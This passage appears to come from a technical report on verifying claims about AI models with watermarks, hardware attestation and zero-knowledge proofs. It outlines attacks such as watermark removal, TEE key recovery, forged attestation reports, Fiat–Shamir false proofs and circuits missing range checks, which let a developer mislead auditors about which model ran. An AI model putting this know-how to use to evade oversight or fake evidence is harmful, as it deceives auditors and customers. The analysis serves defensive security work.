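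None of this contradicts the theorems. In the proofs, the size of the checks can grow with the length of the codeword, but the image scheme keeps them at a small fixed size so that the detector can also read a hidden message. The robustness proof requires a vast supply of decoy checks, but the image scheme's settings leave about one on average, or fewer. The removal attack exploits a detector designed to tolerate a certain amount of random damage, and an attacker who chooses the damage can do more harm with the same amount. The proof by Alrabiah and colleagues covers worst-case damage, so a detector built to its specifications would have a larger margin.

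Each result has its own proposed repair.

- **Key recovery.** Developers can use longer codewords and larger checks. For 128 bits, Wang and colleagues suggest combinations such as 15 positions per check with codewords of $2^{20}$ bits, though larger checks tolerate fewer errors.
- **Weak keys.** A revised key generator makes them extremely rare. It takes longer, with a running time that grows with the cube of the codeword length instead of the square.
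- **Removal.** The main defence is length, and 128 bits would require codewords of more than $2^{24}$ bits. At 32 bits per token, the generous allowance that Wang and colleagues use, that is over 500,000 tokens of text. The largest starting point they consider for an image provides only $2^{16}$ bits. For images, they also recommend that the encoder add more noise of its own and that the scheme drop the message-reading step that keeps the checks small.

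The first two repairs look workable in theory. The third does not fit in outputs of ordinary length, so a public-key watermark of this kind will probably be limited to less than 128 bits of security against removal.

### The key and the network that reads it

Many companies use a different design that adds the watermark after the model has finished the image. One neural network hides a string of bits in the image, and a second reads them back. Developers train the two together on cropped, compressed and rotated images so that the bits survive these changes. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) counts Google's SynthID for images, Meta's Seal family and Adobe's TrustMark among these systems.

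Their main criticism is that the modern designs they analyse have no secret key, so the watermarks have no security against an attacker who knows how the system works. Keeping the last layer of the reading network secret wouldn't help much, because an attacker could reconstruct it from a modest number of watermarked images.

Gesny and Giboulot propose a watermarking system with a secret key and a game to test its security. The attacker has $N$ watermarked images and everything in the system except the key, and tries to mark a new image as the work of a particular user. The system is secure for $N$ images if they don't raise the attacker's average chance of success above that of a random guess. The argument that the system meets this definition is statistical, based on the distribution of internal values in the network that reads the watermark, rather than a reduction to a hard problem such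 as learning parity with noise.

The definition deliberately covers only one of two ways to forge a watermark, in which the attacker estimates the secret key and then uses the system as its owner would. In the other, the attacker ignores the key and looks for a slight change to an image that makes the watermark-reading network produce the same internal values as it would for a genuinely watermarked image. Gesny and Giboulot complain that researchers usually treat both as one security question, and they leave the second to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a neural network.

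Lin and colleagues describe a similar weakness in an earlier proposal for unforgeable image watermarks, which used a neural network to test whether two images were alike. The signatures were sound, but it was easy to find pairs of images that looked completely different to a person and that the network rated as nearly identical. The property-preserving hash avoids this because finding such a pair would break its security assumption. The networks that read image watermarks have no comparable assumption behind them, and a longer secret key would not make them harder to fool.

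## What does key recovery do to a hardware attestation about a model?

A watermark cannot show a customer that the insurer's audited model wrote her letter. A zero-knowledge proof could, but producing one for a large model takes a long time. Trusted hardware is much faster. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor and its memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrator, should be unable to read or alter. The model runs inside this area, and the hardware signs a statement identifying what ran.

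The signing key is inside the chip, and the insurer is not supposed to know it. The forgery game therefore tests the insurer's honesty, as it did when the auditor held the key, but here the insurer may own the server that contains the chip.

### How the hardware produces an attestation

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, simulated computers that can share one physical server. Intel's older SGX protects individual programs, each in its own *enclave*. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a TDX server produces an attestation.

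1. When the virtual machine starts, Intel's TDX module hashes the software loaded into it. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The software inside can add data of its own, such as the hashes of a model and its answer.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the added data in a report, with a tag that requires a secret hardware key to compute.
4. The quoting enclave, a program from Intel, checks the tag and signs the report.

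Intel certifies a long-term key for each server, and that key certifies the key the quoting enclave signs with. The verifier follows this chain of certificates back to Intel and checks that none of them has been revoked. It also checks that the report answers a recent challenge, which rules out old reports, and that the measurement matches the approved software.

Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), which need their own attestation. NVIDIA has published few details of its design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from patents and experiments. Each GPU has a unique identity key, burned into the chip at the factory, and signs its attestation reports with a key derived from such identities.

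Intel (2026) documents a joint procedure in which an Intel service checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA. NVIDIA compares the GPU's report with reference measurements of genuine firmware and drivers, and Intel returns both results in one signed token. The GPU's report is not enough by itself, because the protected virtual machine controls what the GPU receives and shares with it the encryption keys for their connection.

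### What PAL\*M attests

PAL\*M runs on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Each of its reports ties an operation to hashes of all the operation's inputs and outputs. The insurer could attest its model's score on the auditor's test set, then attach another attestation to each decision. Both attestations would contain the model's hash, so a customer could check that the audited model had decided her claim.

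The table shows the main claims PAL\*M supports and how long each took in tests. Llama-3.1-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-2 has 124 million. For operations that used a dataset, the times are for data that stayed on disk.

| Claim | What the report ties together | Test | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statistics | Dataset and result | BookCorpus, a collection of novels | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |
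| Training | Data, settings, architecture, finished model | GPT-2 on BookCorpus | 401 min | 425 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning | Old model, data, settings, new model | Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Quantization (storing weights at lower precision) | Old model, settings, new model | Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5.1% |
| Evaluation | Model, test set, score | Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
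| Chat session | Model, question, answer, history | Llama-3.1-8B, 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
| Single inference | Model, question, answer | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. They divide the added time by the total time, not by the time without PAL\*M, so their percentages are lower than those in the table. Neither calculation includes the overhead of TDX itself, because the baseline was already running it. The overhead is high for single inferences because hashing the 15-gigabyte model takes about 27 seconds, whether the user asks one question or fifty.

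Hardware attestation is still far faster than a zero-knowledge proof of training. PAL\*M added 24 minutes to GPT-2's whole training run, less than Kaizen needs to prove two training steps of a network about a twelfth the size. But the PAL\*M prototype used only one GPU, and attesting training across many machines remains future work.

#### Hashing data that stays on disk

A large dataset may not fit in protected memory, and an attacker who controls the disk could change a record after PAL\*M had hashed it but before the model trained on it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so PAL\*M uses a *multiset hash*:

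$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b \in M} h(b).$$

Here $h$ turns each record into a number, and the numbers are multiplied modulo a large prime. For example, if three records give 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, their product in any order is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. The real prime has 2,048 bits, and finding a different collection with the same remainder should be infeasible if discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

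Ignoring the order completely would let an attacker swap records to influence the training. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each record together with its position in the dataset. If the program requests record 12 and the disk returns record 40, the final hash will be wrong. The method works only when the program reads every record exactly once.

PAL\*M's definitions do not add random bits to its other hashes, so anyone who guesses what was hashed can confirm the guess. A confidential accuracy score would be easy to find, since a percentage with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values.

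### What PAL\*M takes on trust

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host machine, its disk and its network connection. They trust the TDX module, the processor and the GPU hardware to work correctly. They leave side channels, such as timing leaks, to other defences, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

They checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in a protocol's logic while treating its signatures and hashes as perfect. They assumed that the signing key never leaves the quoting enclave. They also treated the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so the analysis does not cover an attacker who reassigns the GPU.

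The forgery game makes a similar assumption, that nothing about the secret key leaks except through the public key and the signatures. This is reasonable when the key's owner wants to protect it, but in hardware attestation, the person with physical access to the device may want to forge the signature.

### Two key recoveries in autumn 2025

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University first recovered an attestation key from an Intel SGX server in an attack they called WireTap. It required physical access to the server and, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack took under 45 minutes. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the key would let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code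 without protection.

WireTap worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Later in October, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to servers with current DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. The attack recovered keys from Intel machines that were fully updated and had Intel's highest trust status. An attacker with those keys could sign reports for SGX or TDX on any processor, with no protected environment running. On AMD's newest servers, the attack recovered a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine, which is a serious leak, but it did not recover AMD's attestation key.

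The team also used the forged reports to defeat GPU attestation, without recovering an NVIDIA key. They presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running workloads, including the interface to a language model, without any protection. The GPU's signature was valid, but the link between the GPU and the virtual machine depended on the processor's report, which the team could now forge.

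Both attacks achieved a total break, the most severe category in the 1988 ranking of signature breaks, although neither solved the mathematical problem that makes the signatures hard to forge. The security theorem for the signature scheme is still correct, but its assumption about the key was false for these machines. An insurer with a recovered key could sign a report that an approved program had measured its model's error at 3%, without running the program or even having a model. All of PAL\*M's claims depend on the same kind of signature, so key recovery would undermine them all.

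### Whose threat model?

The manufacturers consider these attacks out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position on such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because the attacks are out of scope.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. He also notes that the TEE.fail attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel. This requirement would hinder an intruder but not the server's owner, who already controls the operating system.

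Each position makes sense for a different kind of customer. A hospital that rents protected machines from a large cloud company mainly wants protection from hackers, other tenants and compromised administrator accounts, and it may be content to rely on the company's physical security. But if the insurer attests to its own model on its own server, the party the customer distrusts has physical access to the machine. The attacks are therefore in scope for this use, even though the manufacturers exclude physical access.

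### False reports without a stolen key

An attestation can also be false when the key is safe, because it depends on the hardware signing only true measurements. If an attacker can get the hardware to sign a false one, the attestation fails even though nobody has won the forgery game.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated this on Intel TDX. The researchers ran their own virtual machine with software of their choice, and the server issued a valid report containing the measurement of approved software. The attack requires brief physical access to the server and $159 in parts, excluding labour and development. With PAL\*M, the same failure would let a developer replace the program that calculates the hashes and scores while the report still showed the approved one.

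Attackers may not need physical access to the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host forge valid attestation reports. Tom's Hardware describes an earlier attack, Fabricked, with the same outcome and a 100% success rate. These results are harder for a manufacturer to dismiss than physical attacks, because the stated purpose of SEV-SNP is to protect a virtual machine from the host's software.

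A customer can also receive a genuine attestation and still send her data to the wrong machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding an attestation to an encrypted internet connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's attestation while the customer's data went to a compromised server. The weakness affected systems including Meta's private AI processing in WhatsApp.

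### Fixes and revocations in 2026

The servers affected by TEE.fail still have no general fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) cannot fix the memory encryption. A technical paper from Intel (2026), revised in April, lists only partial protection of confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against the replay of old data. A manufacturer can, however, act outside its stated threat model. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, while maintaining that the attack was out of scope.

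Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced a large-scale key revocation in response to these attacks. Revocation works well when the victim of a theft reports it, but an insurer that had extracted its own server's key would not report it, so verifiers would continue to see a valid certificate. Waiting for certificates to expire may not help either, since the GPU's certificate in Intel's sample joint attestation expires on 31 December 9999. Revoking the keys of every vulnerable chip model would also disconnect honest users, and replacement keys on the same chips would be just as exposed.

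Some blockchain projects have instead begun to check where a server is. They accept an attestation only if the machine is in a recognised cloud data centre or, more strictly, if its processor is on a list of processors known to be in secure locations. A key stolen from a server elsewhere is then useless. An employee with access to a listed server could still steal its key, so the customer has to trust the data centre as well as the chip.

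In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors, Diamond Rapids, and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that support for existing SGX servers will continue into the early 2030s. Moving to TDX does not fix the problem, since TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX too. Intel's planned post-quantum cryptography will not fix it either, because a copied key works whichever signature scheme is used.

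### Who must the customer trust?

The customer could rely on a hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof for the same claim, that the audited model decided her case.

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whom she trusts | The chip manufacturers, the authors of the measured software and everyone with physical access to the server | The designers and programmers of the proof system |
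| What else she assumes | The signing key has not leaked, and the hardware signs only true measurements | The underlying mathematical problems are hard |
| A leaked secret that would allow false claims | The attestation key of any server she accepts | None of the prover's; in some systems, a secret from the initial set-up |
| Effect of the insurer owning the machine | The insurer can attack the key or the measurement | None, because the soundness game already assumes a prover with full control of its machine |

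A zero-knowledge proof is therefore much better when the developer is distrusted, if the developer can accept the proving time. With hardware, the parties have to decide who keeps the server. If the insurer keeps it, the insurer can attack the attestation. If the auditor keeps it, the insurer has to load its secret weights onto a machine that the auditor could attack in the same way. They could use an independent data centre if each trusts it not to help the other.

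The insurer could also combine the two methods by attaching a hardware attestation to every decision and producing a zero-knowledge proof for a few that the auditor picks at random afterwards. A stolen attestation key would not help the insurer forge those proofs. But an insurer that used a different model for only a handful of claims would probably escape detection.

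## Do the proof systems and mathematical assumptions underneath still hold?

A zero-knowledge proof means the customer doesn't have to trust whoever runs the server, but only if the mathematics and programming behind the proof are sound. In December 2026, the US government and two AI developers announced that some of the cryptography in use today has mathematical weaknesses, without saying which. A commitment small enough to check by hand shows how such a weakness could affect a claim about a model.

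### A commitment that opens two ways

Pedersen's commitment uses two public numbers, $g$ and $h$. To commit to a message $m$, the developer picks a random $r$ and publishes

$$c = g^m h^r \bmod p,$$

the remainder after dividing by a prime $p$. Take $p = 23$, $g = 2$ and $h = 8$. Message 5 with randomness 4 gives $2^5 \times 8^4 = 131{,}072$, which leaves a remainder of 18. Message 8 with randomness 3 gives $2^8 \times 8^3$, which is also 131,072. The commitment 18 therefore opens to both messages.

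A committer who knows that $h = g^3$ can easily find the second opening. The commitment equals $g^{m + 3r}$, so adding 3 to $m$ and subtracting 1 from $r$ leaves it unchanged. The exponent 3 is called the *discrete logarithm* of $h$ to the base $g$. In the toy example anyone can find it, because the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 steps. Real systems have around $2^{255}$ possible exponents, and the hardness assumption is that nobody can feasibly find the right one.

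Conversely, anyone who has both openings can find the unknown exponent $x$ by solving $5 + 4x = 8 + 3x$, which gives $x = 3$. Breaking the binding property is therefore as hard as finding the logarithm. The developer must not choose $h$, because it could pick an exponent first and calculate $h$ from it. Designers avoid this by deriving $h$ from a public procedure, such as hashing a fixed phrase.

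Hiding doesn't depend on the assumption. For every message from 0 to 10, exactly one value of $r$ from 0 to 10 produces the commitment 18. For message 0, that value is 2. If $r$ is random, the commitment gives no information about the message, even to someone who can calculate every discrete logarithm.

If discrete logarithms became easy to compute, an insurer that had committed to its model with a Pedersen commitment could switch models after the audit. But a rival still couldn't read the weights from the commitment, even one published years earlier.

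A hash commitment would be unaffected because it has no hidden exponent to find. But hash commitments aren't homomorphic, so a system like *zkLLMPoT* could not simply switch to them.

### Which schemes depend on what

The table groups parts of the schemes discussed so far by the problem they rely on. A pairing is an operation on two points of an elliptic curve. Some proof systems use pairings to keep proofs very short. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position.

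| Assumption | Where it is used | What could happen if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithms are hard | *zkLLMPoT*'s commitments; PAL\*M's hash of a dataset kept on disk | A developer changes committed weights; someone swaps training records without changing the hash |
| Problems involving pairings are hard | Groth16, a general-purpose proof system | A prover gets a false statement accepted |
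| Hash collisions are infeasible to find | The hash of the weights in South and colleagues' scheme; the signed file lists that OpenSSF describes; Lin and colleagues' robust signatures | Two different files match one commitment or signature |
| Lattice problems are hard | ML-DSA, the standardised version of the Dilithium signature scheme | An outsider forges an attestation |
| Learning parity with noise is hard | Watermarks based on pseudorandom codes | An outsider can tell which outputs have a watermark |

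Most complete schemes need several of these assumptions. In South and colleagues' scheme, for instance, customers rely on both the hash and whatever assumption underlies the proof system.

A large enough quantum computer would break the schemes in the first two rows, because a known quantum algorithm calculates discrete logarithms quickly. No such computer exists yet. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) reviews general proof protocols and lists five properties that matter for checking AI systems, including post-quantum security and a transparent set-up. A system with a transparent set-up has no initial secret like the exponent of $h$.

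### The disclosures of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems* reproduces the notice. According to the notice, part of the urgency comes from discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government and that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use.

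In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to migrate.

In their own account on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They plan to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead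 of several years from now.

None of these texts names an affected algorithm. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that it does not call any of them broken and that none was approved for national security systems. This makes the list poor evidence of what the companies found.

In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, according to the summary in Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms, although it had published migration timelines for federal agencies as recently as late October. Soghoian thinks NIST's statement of confidence refers to Anthropic's published work on lattices, not to the private disclosures.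 The assurance that the private findings leave the post-quantum standards intact therefore comes mainly from the two companies.

Someone who relies on a model attestation cannot tell from any of this whether the scheme behind it is affected. The weaknesses have always existed, so any affected scheme was already vulnerable when people accepted its earlier proofs and signatures, though perhaps nobody knew how to exploit it.

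The secrecy also matters because the attacker in the binding and soundness games is the developer. If Anthropic or OpenAI made a cryptographic claim about its own model, the company would know about weaknesses that its auditor and customers could not look up. Nothing suggests that either company would misuse this knowledge, or that the weaknesses affect any commitment scheme. But their auditors have good reason to insist on schemes whose security doesn't depend on the older public-key assumptions.

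### What Anthropic's lattice papers claim

Days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic had published a separate set of papers on lattices. In their joint statement, the companies describe the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to these papers. The papers still matter here because two of NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices.

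Both standards use *structured* lattices, whose points follow an algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker. Outside cryptographers received Anthropic's results on 16 November and assessed them in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The most prominent claim is that a quantum algorithm solves certain structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which lies between polynomial and exponential.

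Enlarging a scheme adds far less protection against an attack with this growth rate than a designer who assumed exponential growth would expect. If $n$ doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the exponential $2^n$ rises from $2^{1024}$ to $2^{2048}$, while the quasi-polynomial $n^{\log_2 n}$ rises only from $2^{100}$ to $2^{121}$. These formulas only illustrate growth and do not estimate how much computation Anthropic's attack needs.

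At the sizes in NIST's standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. It would also need a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, or in quantum attacks on the unstructured ones. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices.

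CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. The group still recommends migrating, because a much smaller quantum computer than this attack requires could break existing systems. It also recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic itself wrote that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

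### What migration means for attestations signed today

Breaking an encryption scheme exposes old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If they have recorded the claims that the insurer's customers sent this year, switching to a new scheme next year cannot protect them. Breaking a signature scheme instead harms people who need to check an old signature after the break. A customer who checked the auditor's signature in 2026, when nobody could forge it, was not deceived.

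Suppose the auditor certifies the insurer's commitment in 2026, researchers break the signature scheme in 2032, and a customer sues the insurer in 2033. The insurer presents a certificate dated 2026 with a valid signature. By then, anyone could have forged the signature, so it no longer shows that the auditor signed the certificate.

The auditor can prevent this by signing the certificate again with a post-quantum scheme before the old scheme fails. If the auditor no longer exists, an independent timestamping service could sign a hash of the certificate and its original signature, together with the date. The court would then know that the signature existed before anyone could forge it, provided the service is honest about the date. An archived proof of inference needs the same treatment if it relies on a vulnerable assumption.

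The commitment itself may also need replacing. A hash commitment can stay as long as its hash function remains secure. To replace a Pedersen commitment, the insurer would have to make a new one and prove that it contains the same model, and the auditor would have to check this proof while the old commitment was still binding. If they waited too long, the insurer could link the old certificate to any model, so the auditor would have to repeat the audit with another set of fresh claims.

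The NSA's suite for national security systems includes ML-DSA for general-purpose signatures (Stern, 2026). For software and firmware, it also allows LMS and XMSS, whose security depends on hash functions. LMS and XMSS require the signer to track which one-time keys have been used, which is manageable for an auditor who issues a few certificates a month but awkward for a server that signs every answer. An auditor who wants a certificate to last for decades could sign it with both ML-DSA and a hash-based scheme, and tell customers to require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes, one based on lattices and the other on hashes, in line with CIRG's advice to combine different foundations.

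Hardware attestations will be the hardest to migrate. According to the NSA's notice, firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys that a device's other security checks depend on) may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so some organisations will have to replace equipment. If the signature scheme for an NVIDIA chip's identity key were broken, a software update could not give the chip a new factory identity, even if no attacker had ever had physical access to the chip.

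Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that a June executive order requires the most important systems to switch to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. An attestation signed today with a quantum-vulnerable scheme may therefore still be in use after the deadline for replacing that scheme. It makes sense to record an expiry date in the attestation and name the party responsible for renewing it.

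### Challenges chosen by a hash function

Migration replaces hardness assumptions, but a proof system can also fail because of how it converts an interactive exchange into a single file. Many zero-knowledge proofs begin as interactive protocols in which the prover commits to its calculation, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover answers. The order matters because a prover that knew the challenge before committing could often prepare a false calculation that would pass.

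The insurer can't hold a separate conversation with everyone who might want to check a decision. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed calculating the challenge by hashing everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it by recalculating the hashes. If the prover changes its first message to suit the challenge, the challenge changes too.

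A cheating prover can still try many first messages and hope for a favourable challenge. Song's requirements limit the overall chance of success to at most $2^{-40}$ across $2^{64}$ such attempts. Guaranteeing that limit requires each attempt to succeed with probability at most $2^{-104}$, since $2^{64} \times 2^{-104} = 2^{-40}$.

The Fiat–Shamir transform is sound if the hash function is a random oracle. But the code of a real hash function can be part of the program whose result the prover is proving, which is impossible with a random oracle. Until 2025, the only protocols known to become unsound with a real hash function were artificial.

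Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found such a failure in a standard protocol based on GKR, a well-known proof system for layered calculations. In GKR, the prover makes a claim about the output, and random challenges turn it, layer by layer, into a claim about the input, which the verifier can check. If the claim about the output is false, the claim about the input is almost always false too. Neural networks are also layered, and many proof systems for them build on GKR or its main component, the sum-check protocol (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*).

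Khovratovich and colleagues show that, for every choice of hash function, a corresponding version of the protocol is not *adaptively* sound, meaning that a prover who can choose the statement can get a false one accepted. They construct an explicit circuit (a program written as additions and multiplications) with an accepted proof of a false result. They also show that, for any circuit and any desired output, a second circuit computes exactly the same function and has an accepted proof of that output, whether or not that output is correct.

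This second result matters most for audits. If the insurer supplies the circuit for its model and the auditor tests it on a million claims, a malicious circuit would give the right answer on all of them, because it computes the same function as the honest one. A false proof that the circuit approved a claim it would deny could still pass verification. Any security guarantee must therefore depend on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

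How far this applies in practice is disputed. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "practical attacks", and people use the protocol. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, expects no practical attacks to follow, because the situations the result covers are still highly contrived. He thinks the result matters because it rules out a general proof of security for the transform. Khovratovich and colleagues also have versions in which the circuit doesn't depend on the hash function, but these need either a very deep circuit or further assumptions.

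For AI models, the danger depends largely on who writes the circuit. If the architecture is public and the auditor generates the circuit with standard software, the insurer cannot supply a malicious one. The auditor has much less protection if the insurer keeps its architecture secret and writes the circuit itself. The auditor can also avoid the problem by running the audit interactively and choosing the challenges itself, because the result applies only to challenges generated by a hash function. This works for one audit but is impractical for every customer's claim, and a customer who later reads the transcript has to trust that the auditor chose the challenges honestly.

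### A circuit with a missing check

A sound proof system can still prove the wrong thing if the circuit does not match the model. The circuit is a list of equations, called constraints, and the proof shows that the prover knows values that satisfy them. Software has to translate the model into these constraints, which is difficult because proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, where division with a remainder and comparisons such as "less than" are not basic operations.

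Suppose the insurer's model divides a score of 17 by 5, rounds down to 3, and denies any claim with a result above 2. The circuit asks the prover for a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ and checks that

$$17 = 5q + r \pmod{23}.$$

The correct answer is $q = 3$ and $r = 2$. But $q = 0$ and $r = 17$ also satisfy the equation, so the insurer could prove a result of 0 and approve a favoured customer's claim. Any $q$ works with a suitable $r$. The circuit therefore also needs *range checks*, which force each value to lie between stated limits.

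If the circuit checks only that $r$ is between 0 and 4, the wrong values $q = 8$ and $r = 0$ pass, because 40 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. Also requiring $q$ to be between 0 and 3 keeps $5q + r$ at 19 or less, so the total can't wrap around at 23 and only the correct answer passes.

Without these checks, the proof is valid but for a different calculation. Neither the commitment nor the soundness theorem prevents this, because the prover knows values that satisfy the constraints. The customer sees only the proof, so she wouldn't notice. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that circuits with too few constraints have already let attackers forge transactions in deployed zero-knowledge systems outside AI.

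Developers have a reason to remove checks because proving time grows with the number of constraints. Xue and colleagues cite benchmarks in which proving a model's answer takes at least 10,000 times as much work as calculating it. They studied circuits from ezkl and zkml, two frameworks that translate trained models into constraints. Both build circuits from ready-made parts, each with all the checks it would need on its own, so a later part often includes a check that an earlier part has made unnecessary.

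Developers can easily remove too many checks. Suppose a circuit requires $x + y = 10$, with both $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 10. Either range check is redundant, because the equation and the other check imply it. A developer who tested the checks one at a time would therefore find each unnecessary, but deleting both would make the circuit unsound, because $x = -5$ and $y = 15$ would then pass.

Xue and colleagues wrote a tool that removes a constraint only if the remaining ones still imply it, and that rejects circular arguments like the one about $x$ and $y$. On circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, it removed 25.5% of them on average and reduced proving time by 33.4%. They looked for surplus constraints, not missing ones, so their results do not show that ezkl or zkml leaves any out.

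The tool also treats the original circuit as correct, so if a framework had omitted a check from the start, the shortened circuit would lack it too. An auditor therefore has to compare the constraints with the model itself, and running the model on test claims is not enough. In the example, an honest prover would always supply $q = 3$ and $r = 2$, so every test would give the right result with or without the range checks.

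## Why do claims about a model's behaviour lack a hardness assumption of their own?

To fake a proof about its committed model, the insurer would have to solve a hard problem or exploit a flaw such as a faulty circuit. But its claim that the model is safe, or has no hidden behaviour, can be false without anyone solving a hard problem.

Cryptographers face a similar difficulty when they propose new schemes. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who has a new signature scheme. Alice assumes that someone who has seen many of its signatures still can't produce a new one. Her colleague Bob may wonder how this differs from assuming that the scheme is secure. Goldwasser and Kalai's governing principle in *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2015) is that hardness assumptions should be independent of the constructions that rely on them. An auditor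 who simply assumes that a model is safe makes the same mistake as Alice, by assuming the claim that needs support.

### What makes an assumption usable

Naor prefers assumptions that someone could disprove, if they are false, by solving a public challenge. In the factoring challenge, for example, the challenger multiplies two random $n$-bit primes and publishes the product. Anyone can look for the primes and check an answer by multiplying. This challenge has four useful features.

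- The instance comes at random from a known distribution.
- The security parameter $n$ controls the difficulty. Doubling it makes multiplication a few times slower, but makes factoring by any published method for ordinary computers vastly slower.
- The test of success is exact.
- Outsiders can attempt the challenge without further help from the challenger.

The hardness assumption is then precise: no attacker running for time $t$ can factor a random instance of size $n$ with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

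Few security properties are so easy to test directly. Naor calls resistance to chosen-message forgery only *somewhat falsifiable*. The attacker chooses its queries as it goes, so the designer can't publish a fixed puzzle and has to run the attacker's program to see whether it wins. Zero knowledge is not even somewhat falsifiable, because it requires a simulator for every possible cheating verifier, and a critic who presents a suspicious verifier can't easily show that no simulator exists for it.

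Cryptographers can accept this because a reduction may connect the awkward property to an assumption like the hardness of factoring. A reduction could in principle do the same for a claim that a model is safe, but trained models meet the four requirements poorly, so such a reduction would be hard to construct.

### One model, chosen by the suspect

A key generator draws each key at random, so a security proof can cover typical keys. The insurer chose its one model itself and is the party under suspicion, so a theorem about typical models would not protect its customers.

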